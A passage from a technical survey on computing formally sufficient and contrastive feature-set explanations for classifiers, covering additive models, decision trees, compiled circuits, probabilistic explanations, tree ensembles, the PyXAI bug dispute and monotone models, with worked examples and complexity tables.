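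Ranking can also work when the prediction only has to hold with high probability. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, consider linear units whose free features are 0 or 1 with equal chance. They rank features by weight, with a minus sign for those that count against the prediction, and prove that no other k features give a higher probability than the top k. In the example, fixing only the feature with weight 5 preserves the prediction in seven of eight cases, and fixing only the feature with weight 3 preserves it in five of eight.

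This proof fails if the features have different probabilities. Suppose the feature with weight 5 is present 99% of the time. Fixing it then achieves little, while fixing the feature with weight 3 preserves the prediction more than 99% of the time. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether another efficient method covers this case.

### Naive Bayes classifiers

A naive Bayes classifier estimates how common each feature value is within each class. For each class, it multiplies these probabilities by the overall frequency of the class, then picks the class with the largest product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so with two classes the difference between the sums is an additive score.

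Marques-Silva and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts whether a listener is young or old from their opinions of four radio stations. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes stations 2 and 4. The classifier predicts "young" with a slack of 2.56, and the harms of the four features are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49. Station 3 has no harm because liking it is already evidence against "young", since 2% of young listeners like it, compared with 34% of older ones. Freeing stations 3 and 4 uses 2.49 of the slack, so the listener's opinions of stations 1 and 2 are enough to guarantee the prediction.

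Sorting takes most of the running time, which grows only slightly faster than the number of features. An earlier exact method first compiled the classifier into a decision diagram, which can take exponential time and memory. On 37 datasets, it compiled only 9 of the classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

The sorted order also helps to list every subset-minimal set. The program goes through the features from most to least harmful and branches on whether to keep each one. It ends a branch as soon as the kept features are sufficient, and abandons one if keeping all the remaining features would still not be enough. Every set found this way is subset-minimal because the last feature kept is the least harmful in the set. The set was not sufficient without that feature, so it would not be sufficient if any other feature were removed instead.

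Marques-Silva and colleagues ran the program on 94,174 predictions, with a limit of a million explanations for each. It took 0.23 seconds per prediction on average and at most 12 seconds. Predictions had about 29,000 subset-minimal explanations on average, so a user who sees only one sees a small fraction of the explanations that would have justified the same result.

### Neural additive models

A *neural additive model* has the same form, f(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n), but each term is a small neural network with one input. The exchange argument still applies, but the harms are harder to find because a network's output can be lowest anywhere in the feature's range, whereas a linear term is lowest at one end.

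Finding the highest or lowest point of a ReLU network is NP-hard even when the network has only one input. Bassan and colleagues prove this by encoding the values of many yes-or-no variables as the binary digits of a single number. The network's first layers extract the digits, and its later layers count how many clauses of a logical formula are true. Finding the network's highest point then means finding the values that make the most clauses true.

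Their algorithm works out the order of the harms without computing them exactly. For each feature, it starts with a lower and an upper bound on the lowest value of f_i. A verifier then checks whether f_i stays above the midpoint of the two bounds throughout the allowed range. If so, the midpoint becomes the new lower bound, and if not, the new upper bound. The algorithm repeats this for all features in parallel until their ranges of possible harm no longer overlap. For instance, a feature with a harm between 2.0 and 2.4 ranks above one with a harm between 0.5 and 1.3, and neither needs more precise bounds.

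After ordering the features, the algorithm looks for the smallest k such that the k most harmful features are sufficient. The sufficiency test is monotone, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so binary search can find this k. For 23 features, this takes about five calls to the verifier, compared with 23 for greedy deletion. The search works with any order of the features, but it is guaranteed to find a smallest sufficient set only if they are ordered by harm.

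The ordering stage also needs verifier calls, and Bassan and colleagues reduce their number with two shortcuts. In one, when the verifier finds a point where f_i falls below the midpoint, the value at that point becomes the new upper bound. With these shortcuts, three calls per feature were often enough. For 23 features that makes 69 calls, plus the five in the binary search, which is more than greedy deletion needs in total. If the method saves time, it is because each of the 69 calls involves only one small network and the calls can run in parallel.

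### What the experiments found

Bassan and colleagues tested the method on tumour data (569 samples), a credit dataset (1,000 applicants) and the FICO HELOC credit records (10,459 samples). Their models classified 97%, 95% and 69% of cases correctly. Each feature's network had hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons. The free features could move by up to 0.5 on a normalized scale, or 0.01 for the tumour data. The table shows averages over 50 inputs per dataset, excluding trivial cases such as those where the explanation contained every feature.

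| | Breast cancer (30 features) | Credit (20 features) | FICO HELOC (23 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking: size | 4.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Ranking: time | 36 s | 133 s | 318 s |
| Greedy deletion, listed order: size | 16.6 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| Greedy deletion, listed order: time | 635 s | 474 s | 146 s |
| Greedy deletion, order based on sensitivity: size | 16.3 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Greedy deletion, order based on sensitivity: time | 637 s | 408 s | 250 s |

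Ranking gave the smallest sets on average, but it was not clearly better on every dataset. On the tumour data, greedy deletion averaged more than the 600-second time limit, so many runs probably stopped before removing every feature they could. On the credit data, deleting features in an order based on how sensitive the output is to each one gave sets almost as small as ranking did, but took three times as long. On FICO HELOC, ranking was the slowest of the three methods.

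The size of an explanation also depends on how far the free features may move. When Bassan and colleagues raised the limit for the tumour data from 0.01 to 0.5, the average explanation grew from 4.0 to 9.8 features. On FICO HELOC, lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.1 halved the average from 5.6 to 2.8.

Users of neural additive models normally look at plots of the individual curves, which software draws from sampled points. To test how reliable samples are, Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only 5 to 7 seconds per explanation and gave smaller sets, with 2.7 features on the credit data and 3.0 on FICO HELOC. However, the verifier showed that only 31% and 25% of these sets, respectively, were sufficient.

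One reason is that samples can miss a narrow dip in a curve, which makes a feature look less harmful than it is. Another may be that the binary search checks all the free features at once, and 1,000 points are sparse in so many dimensions. Adding up the lowest sampled value of each curve would avoid only the second problem.

Even accurate plots can mislead users. In one FICO HELOC case, small changes to feature 15 or 18 can reverse a positive prediction, although a user might conclude from the curves that feature 1 alone guarantees it.

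### Near-ties and shared budgets

Two features with almost equal harms slow down the ordering stage, because their bounds must become very precise before they stop overlapping. Bassan and colleagues measured this with two nearly identical one-feature networks, one shifted by a constant. Sorting took 0.08 seconds with a shift of 1, 7.6 seconds with a shift of 0.1, and 37 seconds with a shift of 10^−7, so each extra decimal place added about five seconds. In the models trained on real data, the finest precision required was around 10^−8. For ReLU networks, the number of calls is at worst proportional to the number of digits needed to write down the model, so the algorithm finishes even when features tie exactly.

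The task does not require a complete ordering. The order within the kept features or within the freed ones makes no difference, so only near-ties around the cut-off matter. Although the cut-off is not known in advance, an algorithm that alternated between sorting and searching could skip many comparisons.

Independence is a stricter requirement. Harms add up only if each feature can reach its worst value whatever the others do, so the allowed region must be a box, with a separate range for each feature. Bassan and colleagues' definition also permits regions in which the features share a budget of change, but their proof covers only boxes because it adds up separate worst cases. Their experiments also use boxes.

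Ranking can fail to find the smallest explanation when features share a budget. Suppose the changes to features A, B and C may add up to at most 1, and the slack is 3.7. Changing A lowers the score by 3 per unit. Changing B or C lowers it by 4 per unit, but only for the first half unit, so by at most 2. Ranked by separate harm, A comes first with 3, and B and C tie at 2. Freeing both B and C can lower the score by 4, since half the budget is enough for each. This exceeds the slack, so if we free the least harmful features first, we can free only one of them and must keep two features fixed. But freeing A and B can lower the score by only 3.5. Half a unit of change to B lowers it by 2, and the remaining half unit, applied to A, lowers it by 1.5. This is within the slack, so fixing C alone is enough.

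Real features often depend on one another too. If some combinations of values never occur, a set of features that is sufficient across all combinations is still sufficient across those that do occur, but it may be larger than necessary. Programs often store a feature such as marital status as several yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is 1. Marques-Silva and colleagues remove this dependence by treating the columns as a single feature with a list of values.

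### Which questions stay hard

In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) worked out the complexity of a range of questions about additive models. The complexity depends on the values that features can take and on the kind of term. *Splines*, one kind of term, are curves made of polynomial pieces, usually cubic, and one can calculate their lowest points directly.

| Question | Short list of values, any kind of term | Continuous features, spline terms | Continuous features, network or boosted-tree terms |
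|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | P | P | coNP-hard |
| Is there a contrastive set of at most k features? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this feature irrelevant for every input? | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| How many completions does the model accept? | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first column suggests a way to avoid the verifier. If each feature takes only 100 values, say, a program can evaluate the feature's term at all of them and compute the harm exactly, even if the term is a neural network. Many developers of additive models already sort continuous features into bins before training. The guarantee covers only the values evaluated, so this method works best when the model itself receives binned inputs.

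When the features are continuous and the terms are networks, finding a smallest sufficient set is still hard, but less so than for general networks. It is no longer among the hardest problems on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A reasonable number of calls to a solver for NP problems is enough, because ranking the features removes the need to choose among sets and leaves only the checks for sufficiency.

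Global questions can be harder than local ones. In the linear example, the feature with weight 1 matters for some input only if some of the other weights can add up to exactly 5, so that it decides whether the total reaches 6. The weight 5 alone does this, as do 3 and 2 together. In general, deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is NP-complete. A program can therefore quickly find a smallest explanation for any single applicant but have no fast way to tell which features the model never uses. With continuous features, the others can bring the score right up to the threshold, so a feature is irrelevant only if its own term contributes nothing, which is easy to check for splines.

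Exact counting is hard in all three columns. If each feature takes only a few values, rounding the model's coefficients to a few digits makes counting manageable, because a program can then tabulate how many combinations of values give each possible total.

### What happens when features interact

Many relationships are not additive. For example, the number of people who rent a bicycle at eight in the morning depends on whether it is a working day, so separate curves for the hour and the type of day cannot describe it fully. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared additive models with models that also contain terms for pairs of features, and the benefit of the pair terms varied by task. With terms built from boosted trees, pair terms reduced the typical error on a bicycle-rental dataset from 99.8 to 49.4. They made almost no difference on income and diabetes data, where a standard accuracy measure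 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.928 to 0.929 and from 0.829 to 0.831, respectively.

*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) notes that the number of possible terms grows exponentially with the number of features per term, so developers usually use at most two features per term. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) describes a model that developers can adjust gradually from letting features interact freely to being strictly additive. The exchange argument holds only when the model is strictly additive.

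A single product term can make the ranking miss the smallest explanation. Suppose the score is 4·x1·x2 + 3·x3 + 3·x4 for yes-or-no features, the threshold is 5, and all four features are 1. The total is 10, so the slack is 5. Freeing x1 or x2 alone can lower the score by 4, while freeing x3 or x4 alone can lower it by 3. The ranking therefore frees x3 or x4 first, after which the remaining slack is too small to free another feature, so three stay fixed. But freeing x1 and x2 together also lowers the score by at most 4, because the product is already 0 once either of them is 0. This leaves {3,4} fixed, which guarantees a total of 6 and is the only smallest set.

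Interactions can also make every feature look harmless on its own. In the earlier lender's model, x1 OR (x2 AND x3), an applicant with all three assets is still approved if any one of them becomes uncertain. A ranking based on these individual effects therefore doesn't show that the guarantor (x1) alone is enough for approval. Monotone models like this one make it easy to check whether a set of features is enough, but the harm from making one feature uncertain can depend on which others are uncertain.

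Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz leave the effect of interactions to future work, but a reduction from Vertex Cover shows that no efficient ranking method can handle pair terms in general unless P = NP. Given any graph, the model has a binary feature x_i for each vertex i, and its score is the sum of the terms −(1 − x_i)(1 − x_j) over all edges between vertices i and j. The model outputs 1 if the score is at least 0. When all features are 1, the score is 0. It falls below 0 only if both ends of some edge become 0, so a set of features is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one end of every edge. Finding a smallest sufficient set is therefore the Vertex Cover problem, which is NP-hard.

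If only a few features interact, the others can still be ranked. A program can try every way of fixing and freeing the interacting features, compute their joint worst case each time, and then free the other features in ranked order as far as the remaining slack allows. Six interacting features give 64 cases to try, and thirty give about a billion.

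## What becomes easy for decision trees and compiled logic?

Features can interact in any way in a decision tree, so ranking them one at a time can miss the smallest explanation. But checking whether a set of features is enough to guarantee the prediction takes only a single pass through the tree. Greedy deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal sufficient set in polynomial time, although finding a smallest one is NP-complete. Converting other models into a suitable logical form makes the check fast for them too, but the form can be exponentially larger than the model. The check becomes hard when constraints link the features or when the model combines many trees by voting. If the prediction only has to hold with high probability, the check stays fast, but greedy deletion can fail to find a subset-minimal set.

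### Reading explanations off a tree

*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small decision tree with four yes-or-no features. The tree tests x1 first. If x1 is 1, it outputs the value of x3. If x1 is 0, it tests x2 and outputs 1 if x2 is 1, or the value of x4 if x2 is 0. For the input (0,0,1,1), the tree tests x1, x2 and x4, and outputs 1.

To check whether a set of features is sufficient, a program removes the branches that contradict their fixed values. If a path to the opposite answer remains, some input with those fixed values follows it and changes the prediction, so the set is not sufficient. The program visits each node at most once, so the check takes time linear in the size of the tree.

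Two paths in the example lead to 0. One requires x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x4 = 0. The input differs from it only on x4, so only fixing feature 4 blocks it. The other requires x1 = 1 and x3 = 0. The input differs from it on both, so fixing either feature 1 or feature 3 blocks it. The subset-minimal sufficient sets are therefore {1,4} and {3,4}.

The path that the input follows, {1,2,4}, is sufficient but not minimal. A simpler example is a tree for f = x2 that needlessly tests x1 first and then tests x2 on both branches. Every path contains both features, although x2 alone determines every prediction. With ten needless tests at the top, every path would contain eleven features, but every minimal explanation would still contain only x2. An explanation can also include a feature that the path never tests, as {3,4} does for (0,0,1,1).

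Trained trees have redundant paths too. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a tree with 1,241 nodes on the Adult income dataset. Its paths had an average of 10.7 tests, and greedy deletion left an average of 6.9 features. Some of the difference may come from paths that test a feature more than once.

The same view of the tree explains why a smallest contrastive set is easier to find than a smallest sufficient one. Each path to the opposite answer gives a contrastive set, made up of the features on which the input disagrees with the path. The path with the fewest disagreements gives a smallest contrastive set. A smallest sufficient set must include at least one feature from each of these sets, and finding one is NP-complete.

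A satisfiability solver can choose which features to fix. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) use one variable per feature to record whether it is fixed, and one per node to record whether some completion of the fixed features reaches it. The root is always reachable. If a reachable node tests a free feature, both of its children are reachable. If it tests a fixed feature, only the child matching that feature's value is reachable. The solver looks for a set of at most k fixed features that makes every leaf with the opposite answer unreachable. For n features, the size of the formula grows in proportion to nk plus the size of the tree.

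In practice, greedy deletion finds sets that are nearly as small as possible. Izza and colleagues used a related kind of solver to compute the smallest sets for trees trained on seven datasets. On average, these sets had at most 0.1 fewer features than the greedy ones. The solver took between 0.35 and 16 seconds per explanation on average, while greedy deletion took about a hundredth of a second or less.

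### Which other models pass the same test

*On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers* (Cooper and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives a general criterion for when one subset-minimal set is easy to find. It applies to any family of yes-or-no classifiers that is *closed under fixing features*, meaning that fixing some inputs of a classifier in the family gives another classifier in the family. Decision trees meet this condition because fixing a feature only removes branches. For such a family, positive predictions can be explained efficiently exactly when it is possible to decide efficiently whether a classifier in the family always outputs 1. The same holds for negative predictions, with 0 in place of 1.

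One half of the proof uses greedy deletion. Fixing some features leaves a model in the same family, and those features are sufficient if that model always gives the same answer. The other half uses a fast explainer to check whether a model always outputs 1. Someone runs the model on any input and, if it outputs 1, asks for an explanation. The explainer returns the empty set exactly when the model always outputs 1. The same criterion determines whether contrastive sets are easy to find.

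Their example is a bank that lends to a couple if at least one partner earns enough and at least one is young enough:

max(salary1, salary2) ≥ minimum salary, and min(age1, age2) ≤ maximum age.

If both partners meet both conditions, the approval has four subset-minimal explanations, each with one salary and one age. If both earn enough but are too old, the refusal has only one, which consists of both ages. A program can check whether the first partner's salary and age are enough for approval by giving the other partner the lowest possible salary and the highest possible age and running the rule once.

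Many classifiers compare a score with a threshold. To explain why a score is above the threshold, a program must find the lowest score that the free features allow. It must find the highest to explain why a score is not above the threshold. One can be much harder to find than the other. A score is *submodular* if it has diminishing returns, for example if a couple's second salary adds less to it than the first. It is *supermodular* if it has increasing returns.

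| Kind of classifier | Explaining a positive prediction | Explaining a negative prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score | P | P |
| Monotone score | P | P |
| Submodular score | P | hard unless P = NP |
| Supermodular score | hard unless P = NP | P |
| Logical formula made of ANDs joined by OR | hard unless P = NP | P |

Suppose each point in a graph is a yes-or-no feature and the score counts the lines whose ends have different values. This score is submodular. With some points fixed, its lowest value is a minimum cut, which fast algorithms can find, but its highest value is a maximum cut, which is NP-hard to find. A program can therefore quickly explain why a score was high enough, but has no known fast way to explain why a score was too low.

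Cooper and Marques-Silva also consider models in which every feature has finitely many values and the score is a sum of terms from a fixed, finite list of functions. They show that, depending on the list, finding an explanation either can be done in polynomial time or is NP-hard.

The criterion only covers finding one subset-minimal explanation efficiently. Decision trees meet it, even though finding an explanation with the fewest features is hard for them. For linear classifiers, finding an explanation with the fewest features is also efficient, but Cooper and Marques-Silva prove that finding two subset-minimal explanations that differ in at least a given number of features is NP-hard. A bank that wants to show an applicant two very different reasons for a decision may therefore face a hard problem.

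### Compiling a model into an easier form

*Compilation* means rewriting a model in a form that makes later questions easy to answer. A *decision diagram* is a decision tree whose branches can merge again, which can save a great deal of space. For example, a tree that decides whether an odd number of 20 features are 1 needs about a million leaves. A diagram needs 39 test nodes, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. Checking a set still takes one pass if no path tests a feature more than once.

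A more flexible form, *d-DNNF*, is a circuit of AND and OR gates over features and their negations. The parts joined by an AND share no features, and the parts joined by an OR are never true at the same time. A program can therefore count the inputs the circuit accepts by multiplying counts at each AND and adding them at each OR.

The lender's rule from earlier, x1 OR (x2 AND x3), breaks the condition on OR because an applicant can have a guarantor as well as income and savings, and would then be counted twice. Writing the rule as x1 OR (NOT x1 AND x2 AND x3) fixes this. With only x2 fixed at 1, the first part accepts two completions and the second accepts one, for a total of three out of four, so {2} is not sufficient. With x2 and x3 both fixed at 1, each part accepts one completion, for a total of two out of two, so {2,3} is sufficient.

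The hard part is building the compiled form. Take the formula (x1 AND y1) OR … OR (x20 AND y20). A decision diagram that tests each x next to its partner y needs 40 test nodes. One that tests all the x features first needs about two million, because each combination of x values needs its own path. Some functions have no small diagram under any feature order. No fast compiler can turn every formula into a small d-DNNF unless counting a formula's solutions, which is #P-complete, is also easy. The earlier failures to compile naive Bayes classifiers show that this matters in practice.

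Neural networks can be much harder to compile than single neurons. A single neuron with 100 yes-or-no inputs and weights of 1 or −1 compiles into a diagram with at most about 5,000 test nodes, because the diagram only has to track the running total. A diagram for ten such neurons may have to track ten totals at once, which allows up to about 10^20 combinations. A program can still compile a network with few inputs from the table of outputs described earlier.

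Marques-Silva (2026) writes in *Trustable Explainable AI* that methods for compiling neural networks date from at least 2017, but that compiling complex models still has serious scaling problems. He also sees no improvement since 2019 in computing subset-minimal explanations that hold over a neural network's whole input space, rather than only within some distance of the input.

### When the prediction only has to be likely

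A guarantee that covers every completion can require many features. Explanations can be shorter if a set is accepted when at least a fraction δ of its completions give the same prediction. For trees, this fraction is easy to compute by counting the completions that reach each leaf and adding up the counts for leaves with that prediction. The search is harder, because the test is no longer monotone.

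Arenas and colleagues show this with a tree on three yes-or-no features. The tree outputs 1 unless exactly two features are 1. For the input (1,1,1), the fractions are as follows.

| Features fixed at 1 | Completions with output 1 |
|---|---|
| all three | 1 of 1 |
| any two | 1 of 2 |
| any one | 2 of 4 |
| none | 5 of 8 |

With δ = 5/8, greedy deletion keeps all three features because removing any one of them lowers the fraction to 1/2, even though the empty set meets the threshold.

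Arenas and colleagues prove that finding a smallest set in decision trees is NP-hard for every fixed δ above 0 and up to 1. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal set when δ is part of the input. It is not known whether the second result also holds when δ is fixed at a value such as 0.9.

The proof for subset-minimal sets starts from a list of clauses, each an OR of two conditions. A tree can use some free features to pick a clause at random and then test its two conditions, so the fraction of completions with output 1 equals the average fraction of true clauses. Fixing a variable may make some clauses more likely to be true and others less likely, so freeing one variable may lower the average even though freeing several together would not. A reduction from Clique shows that deciding whether any group of variables can be freed without lowering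 the average is NP-hard.

The problem becomes easy again if different parts of the tree share few features. A tree's *split number* is the largest number of features that any node's subtree shares with the rest of the tree. If it is at most some constant c, Arenas and colleagues find smallest sets in polynomial time for any δ, including δ = 1. Their algorithm works upwards from the leaves. For each subtree, it records the best achievable fraction for every number of fixed features and every choice of which shared features to fix. Each subtree has at most 2^c choices of shared features, which is 32 when c is 5 but about a billion when c is 30, so the method suits only trees that rarely reuse features across branches.

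A less demanding goal is a locally minimal set, from which no single feature can be removed. Izza and colleagues look for one with a single greedy pass, but this can leave a removable feature in the set. For example, with the model x1 OR NOT x2, the input (1,1) and δ = 0.6, a pass that starts with feature 1 keeps it, because fixing x2 alone preserves the prediction in only half the cases. The pass then drops feature 2. Feature 1 could now be dropped too, since the prediction holds in three of four cases with nothing fixed. Repeating the pass until nothing changes produces a locally minimal set and still takes polynomial time.

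In their experiments, between 96.4% and 100% of the greedy sets were also subset-minimal, depending on the dataset and δ. The table gives average sizes for four of the seven datasets.

| Dataset | Tests on the path | Greedy, δ = 1 | Greedy, δ = 0.95 | Greedy, δ = 0.9 | Smallest, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 10.7 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Letter recognition | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
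| Chess endgames | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Spam e-mail | 8.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Allowing a 10% chance of a different prediction shortened the explanations for spam by two thirds but hardly changed those for letters. Izza and colleagues also ran Anchor, which estimates such probabilities from samples, with a target of preserving the prediction in 95% of completions. On the spam tree with uniformly sampled data, its explanations averaged 28 features, took 835 seconds, and preserved the prediction in only 65% of completions.

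These percentages give every combination of feature values equal weight, so a set that works for 90% of combinations may work for a much larger or smaller share of real e-mails.

For compiled models that allow features to be fixed quickly, Izza and colleagues prove that locally minimal sets are easy to find if and only if completions are easy to count. The easy cases include d-DNNF. All these results concern one input at a time. Yang (2026) reports in *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation* that explanations averaged over inputs can be tractable even for complex models.

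### When features constrain one another

An explanation can also take into account that some combinations of values never occur. Cooper and Marques-Silva imagine a medicine that doctors may prescribe to anyone with flu who is not pregnant. Alice is pregnant, which is enough to explain why she did not receive it. Bob received it, and his case has two subset-minimal explanations: he has flu and is not pregnant, or he has flu and is a man. The rule does not test sex, so the second explanation is valid only because the example assumes that men cannot be pregnant.

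*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024) treats an explanation as a rule that covers some of the inputs. Comparing rules by the possible inputs they cover can reveal redundancy that a test for subset-minimality would not. "Has flu and is not pregnant" covers every man with flu and many women, so Bob's second explanation adds nothing to the first.

Constraints can also make the check hard, even for a tree with a single test. Suppose the tree outputs the value of y, the input has y = 1, and the only constraint is that y must be 1 unless the other features satisfy some logical formula. The empty set is then sufficient exactly when no possible input has y = 0. This is equivalent to the formula never being true, which is coNP-complete to decide.

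Some kinds of constraint don't cause this problem. Cooper and Marques-Silva call a constraint *min-closed* if taking the lower value of each feature from any two possible inputs gives another possible input, and *max-closed* if taking the higher values does. "Years of employment cannot exceed age" is both min-closed and max-closed, and explanations for linear scores over finitely many values stay easy to find under this constraint. The rule that men cannot be pregnant is min-closed but not max-closed when 1 stands for "man" and for "pregnant", because taking the higher values from a man and a pregnant woman gives a pregnant man.

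### When many trees vote

A *random forest* predicts by a vote of many decision trees, and *boosted trees* add up their trees' weighted outputs. Such combinations are called *ensembles*, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* compares them by the number, size and kind of their members.

| Question about one input | One model | A fixed number of models | Any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
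| Trees: is this set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Trees: is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | NP-complete | complete for the second level |
| Linear models: is this set sufficient? | P | coNP-complete from two models | coNP-complete |
| Linear models: is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | P | complete for the second level from five models | complete for the second level |

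With a few trees, a program can try every combination of one leaf from each tree, check whether some input that agrees with the fixed features reaches all of those leaves, and count the votes. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, while a hundred trees with four leaves each give about 10^60. A few large trees are therefore easier to explain than many small ones, and making the trees smaller does not help if their number can grow without limit.

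The search for compatible leaves is a form of Clique. If we connect two leaves of different trees whenever some input can reach both, a possible combination of votes is a group of leaves that are all connected to each other. The check is therefore unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in the number of trees alone, but it is tractable in this sense if the number of leaves per tree is also bounded.

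An ensemble of two linear models is already hard to explain because it can test whether the weights of the features present add up to exactly T. One model outputs 1 if the total is at least T, the other outputs 1 if it is at most T, and the ensemble outputs 1 only if both do. Deciding whether any choice of features gives a total of exactly T is the NP-complete problem that also made global questions hard for a single linear model. This problem becomes easy if the weights have only a few digits.

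Solvers can often explain real forests anyway. Marques-Silva's 2026 overview lists random forests and boosted trees as hard in theory but manageable in practice, unlike neural networks. Recent results are more mixed. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) compares PyXAI, a software library built on satisfiability solvers, with a method based on answer set programming, in which a solver searches for solutions to a list of logical rules. Both found contrastive explanations in every run on single trees. On random forests, PyXAI found one contrastive explanation in 60.8% of runs, and the answer set method found one in every run. PyXAI listed all the contrastive explanations in 42.6% of runs, compared with 6.4% for the answer set method.

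Forests can also be compiled. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) reports compiling forests of at least 50 trees on 12 of 19 datasets. Listing all the explanations was then efficient on most datasets, with two exceptions. One exception was the ionosphere dataset, which had the most features and produced many more explanations.

### The dispute over PyXAI

A proof that an algorithm is correct does not guarantee that a program implements it correctly. The PyXAI software computes explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues present these explanations as faithful because the software works from the model itself. In 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported that some of the software's explanations were not sufficient and that many were not subset-minimal.

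PyXAI's developers confirmed one bug in their reply, *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*. When the trees in a forest split evenly between two classes, the software applied the wrong tie-break rule, which sometimes led to incorrect explanations. The developers consider such cases infrequent and have fixed the bug.

They attribute most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. The critics looked for minimal sets of features, each fixed at its exact value. PyXAI looks for minimal sets of the conditions that appear in the trees, such as "A > 5". The developers give the example of a forest that predicts "yes" if

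(A > 5 and not A > 30) or (A > 5 and not B).

Suppose A is a patient's age, B is whether the patient is vaccinated, and the patient is 25 and unvaccinated. Fixing the age at 25 guarantees a "yes", so under the critics' definition {A} is the only subset-minimal set. PyXAI returns two explanations, "older than 5 and not older than 30" and "older than 5 and not vaccinated". The critics count the second as an error because it involves B. The developers answer that it also covers an unvaccinated 60-year-old, to whom "aged 25" does not apply. They add that a doctor who knows children must not have the medicine could tell from the condition "older than 5" that the model is wrong.

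The reply also says that PyXAI needs information about how the conditions are related, for example that anyone over 30 is also over 20. The developers call this information a *domain theory*. They reran two of the contrastive explanations that the critics had reported as wrong, and with a domain theory the software no longer produced them.

The developers have a reasonable case on definitions, and three of the critics themselves co-wrote *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025), which describes a way to compute explanations that are as general as possible. But the developers' answer does not make PyXAI's results minimal in the critics' sense. A user who reads only the feature names may get a set with a redundant feature, and one who leaves out the domain theory may get a wrong answer. In July 2026, Marques-Silva again cited the 2025 paper as evidence that publicly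 available explainers can contain bugs.

A separate program can test whether a set of features meets the critics' definition. It checks that the set is sufficient, then that removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A set of ten features takes eleven checks, each of which is fast for a single tree but may need a solver for a forest.

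## How far does a monotone model help?

In a monotone model, the output never falls when a feature rises. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, it is therefore enough to set every other feature to the end of its range that counts against the prediction and see whether the prediction holds. Greedy deletion then finds a subset-minimal set with two runs of the model per feature, even for a large neural network. Finding a smallest set is still NP-hard in general. El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022), in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*, state that a simple ranking solves this problem if the network's activation functions are continuous, but a seven-feature counterexample disproves this.

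### One worst case instead of many

Suppose a lender uses a monotone network and wants to know whether a particular set of an applicant's features guarantees approval. A program can check this by setting all the other features to their lowest values and running the network once. If the network still approves the applicant, the set guarantees approval, because raising the other features can't turn an approval into a refusal. To explain a refusal, the program uses the highest values instead. If a feature counts against approval, as existing debt does, the program first reverses its sign.

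The program needs only the direction and range of each feature. It does not need access to the model's internals, and it works whether or not the features interact.

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, give an algorithm for models with any number of ordered classes. Their example is a model that grades students. The final score is the larger of two numbers, the mark for an optional project and the weighted average

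0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework.

All marks run from 0 to 10. A score of at least 9 earns an A, and the thresholds for B, C, D and E are 7, 5, 4 and 2. One student has 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 0 for the project, which gives a score of 9.5 and an A.

The algorithm keeps two copies of the input, one low and one high. To test whether a feature can be free, it sets the feature to its lowest value in the low copy and its highest in the high copy. If the model gives both copies the same grade, every input between them also gets that grade, so the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm restores the original value in both copies.

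| Feature freed | Low copy | Grade | High copy | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiz | (0,10,5,0) | C | (10,10,5,0) | A | keep |
| exam | (10,0,5,0) | E | (10,10,5,0) | A | keep |
| homework | (10,10,0,0) | A | (10,10,10,0) | A | drop |
| project | (10,10,0,0) | A | (10,10,10,10) | A | drop |

The quiz and exam marks therefore guarantee the A. For the top grade, checking the low copy alone would have been enough, but a middle grade requires checking both copies, because the score could rise above the grade or fall below it.

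A similar algorithm works in reverse to find contrastive sets. It starts with all features free and fixes them one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if the two copies still get different grades. In the example, it returns only the exam, because the student would lose the A with a low enough exam mark.

### Comparison with sampling

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their program, MonoXP, with the sampling method Anchor on a monotone decision tree that predicts bankruptcy risk and a monotone ensemble trained on diabetes data.

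| | Bankruptcy risk (39 inputs) | Diabetes (69 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the model, Anchor | 1,217 | 2,967 |
| Runs of the model, MonoXP | 24 | 16 |
| Time, Anchor | 0.11 s | 11.2 s |
| Time, MonoXP | 0.009 s | 1.8 s |
| Features per explanation, Anchor | 2.18 | 1.26 |
| Features per explanation, MonoXP | 2.0 | 1.27 |
| Anchor explanations with exceptions | 64.1% | 18.8% |

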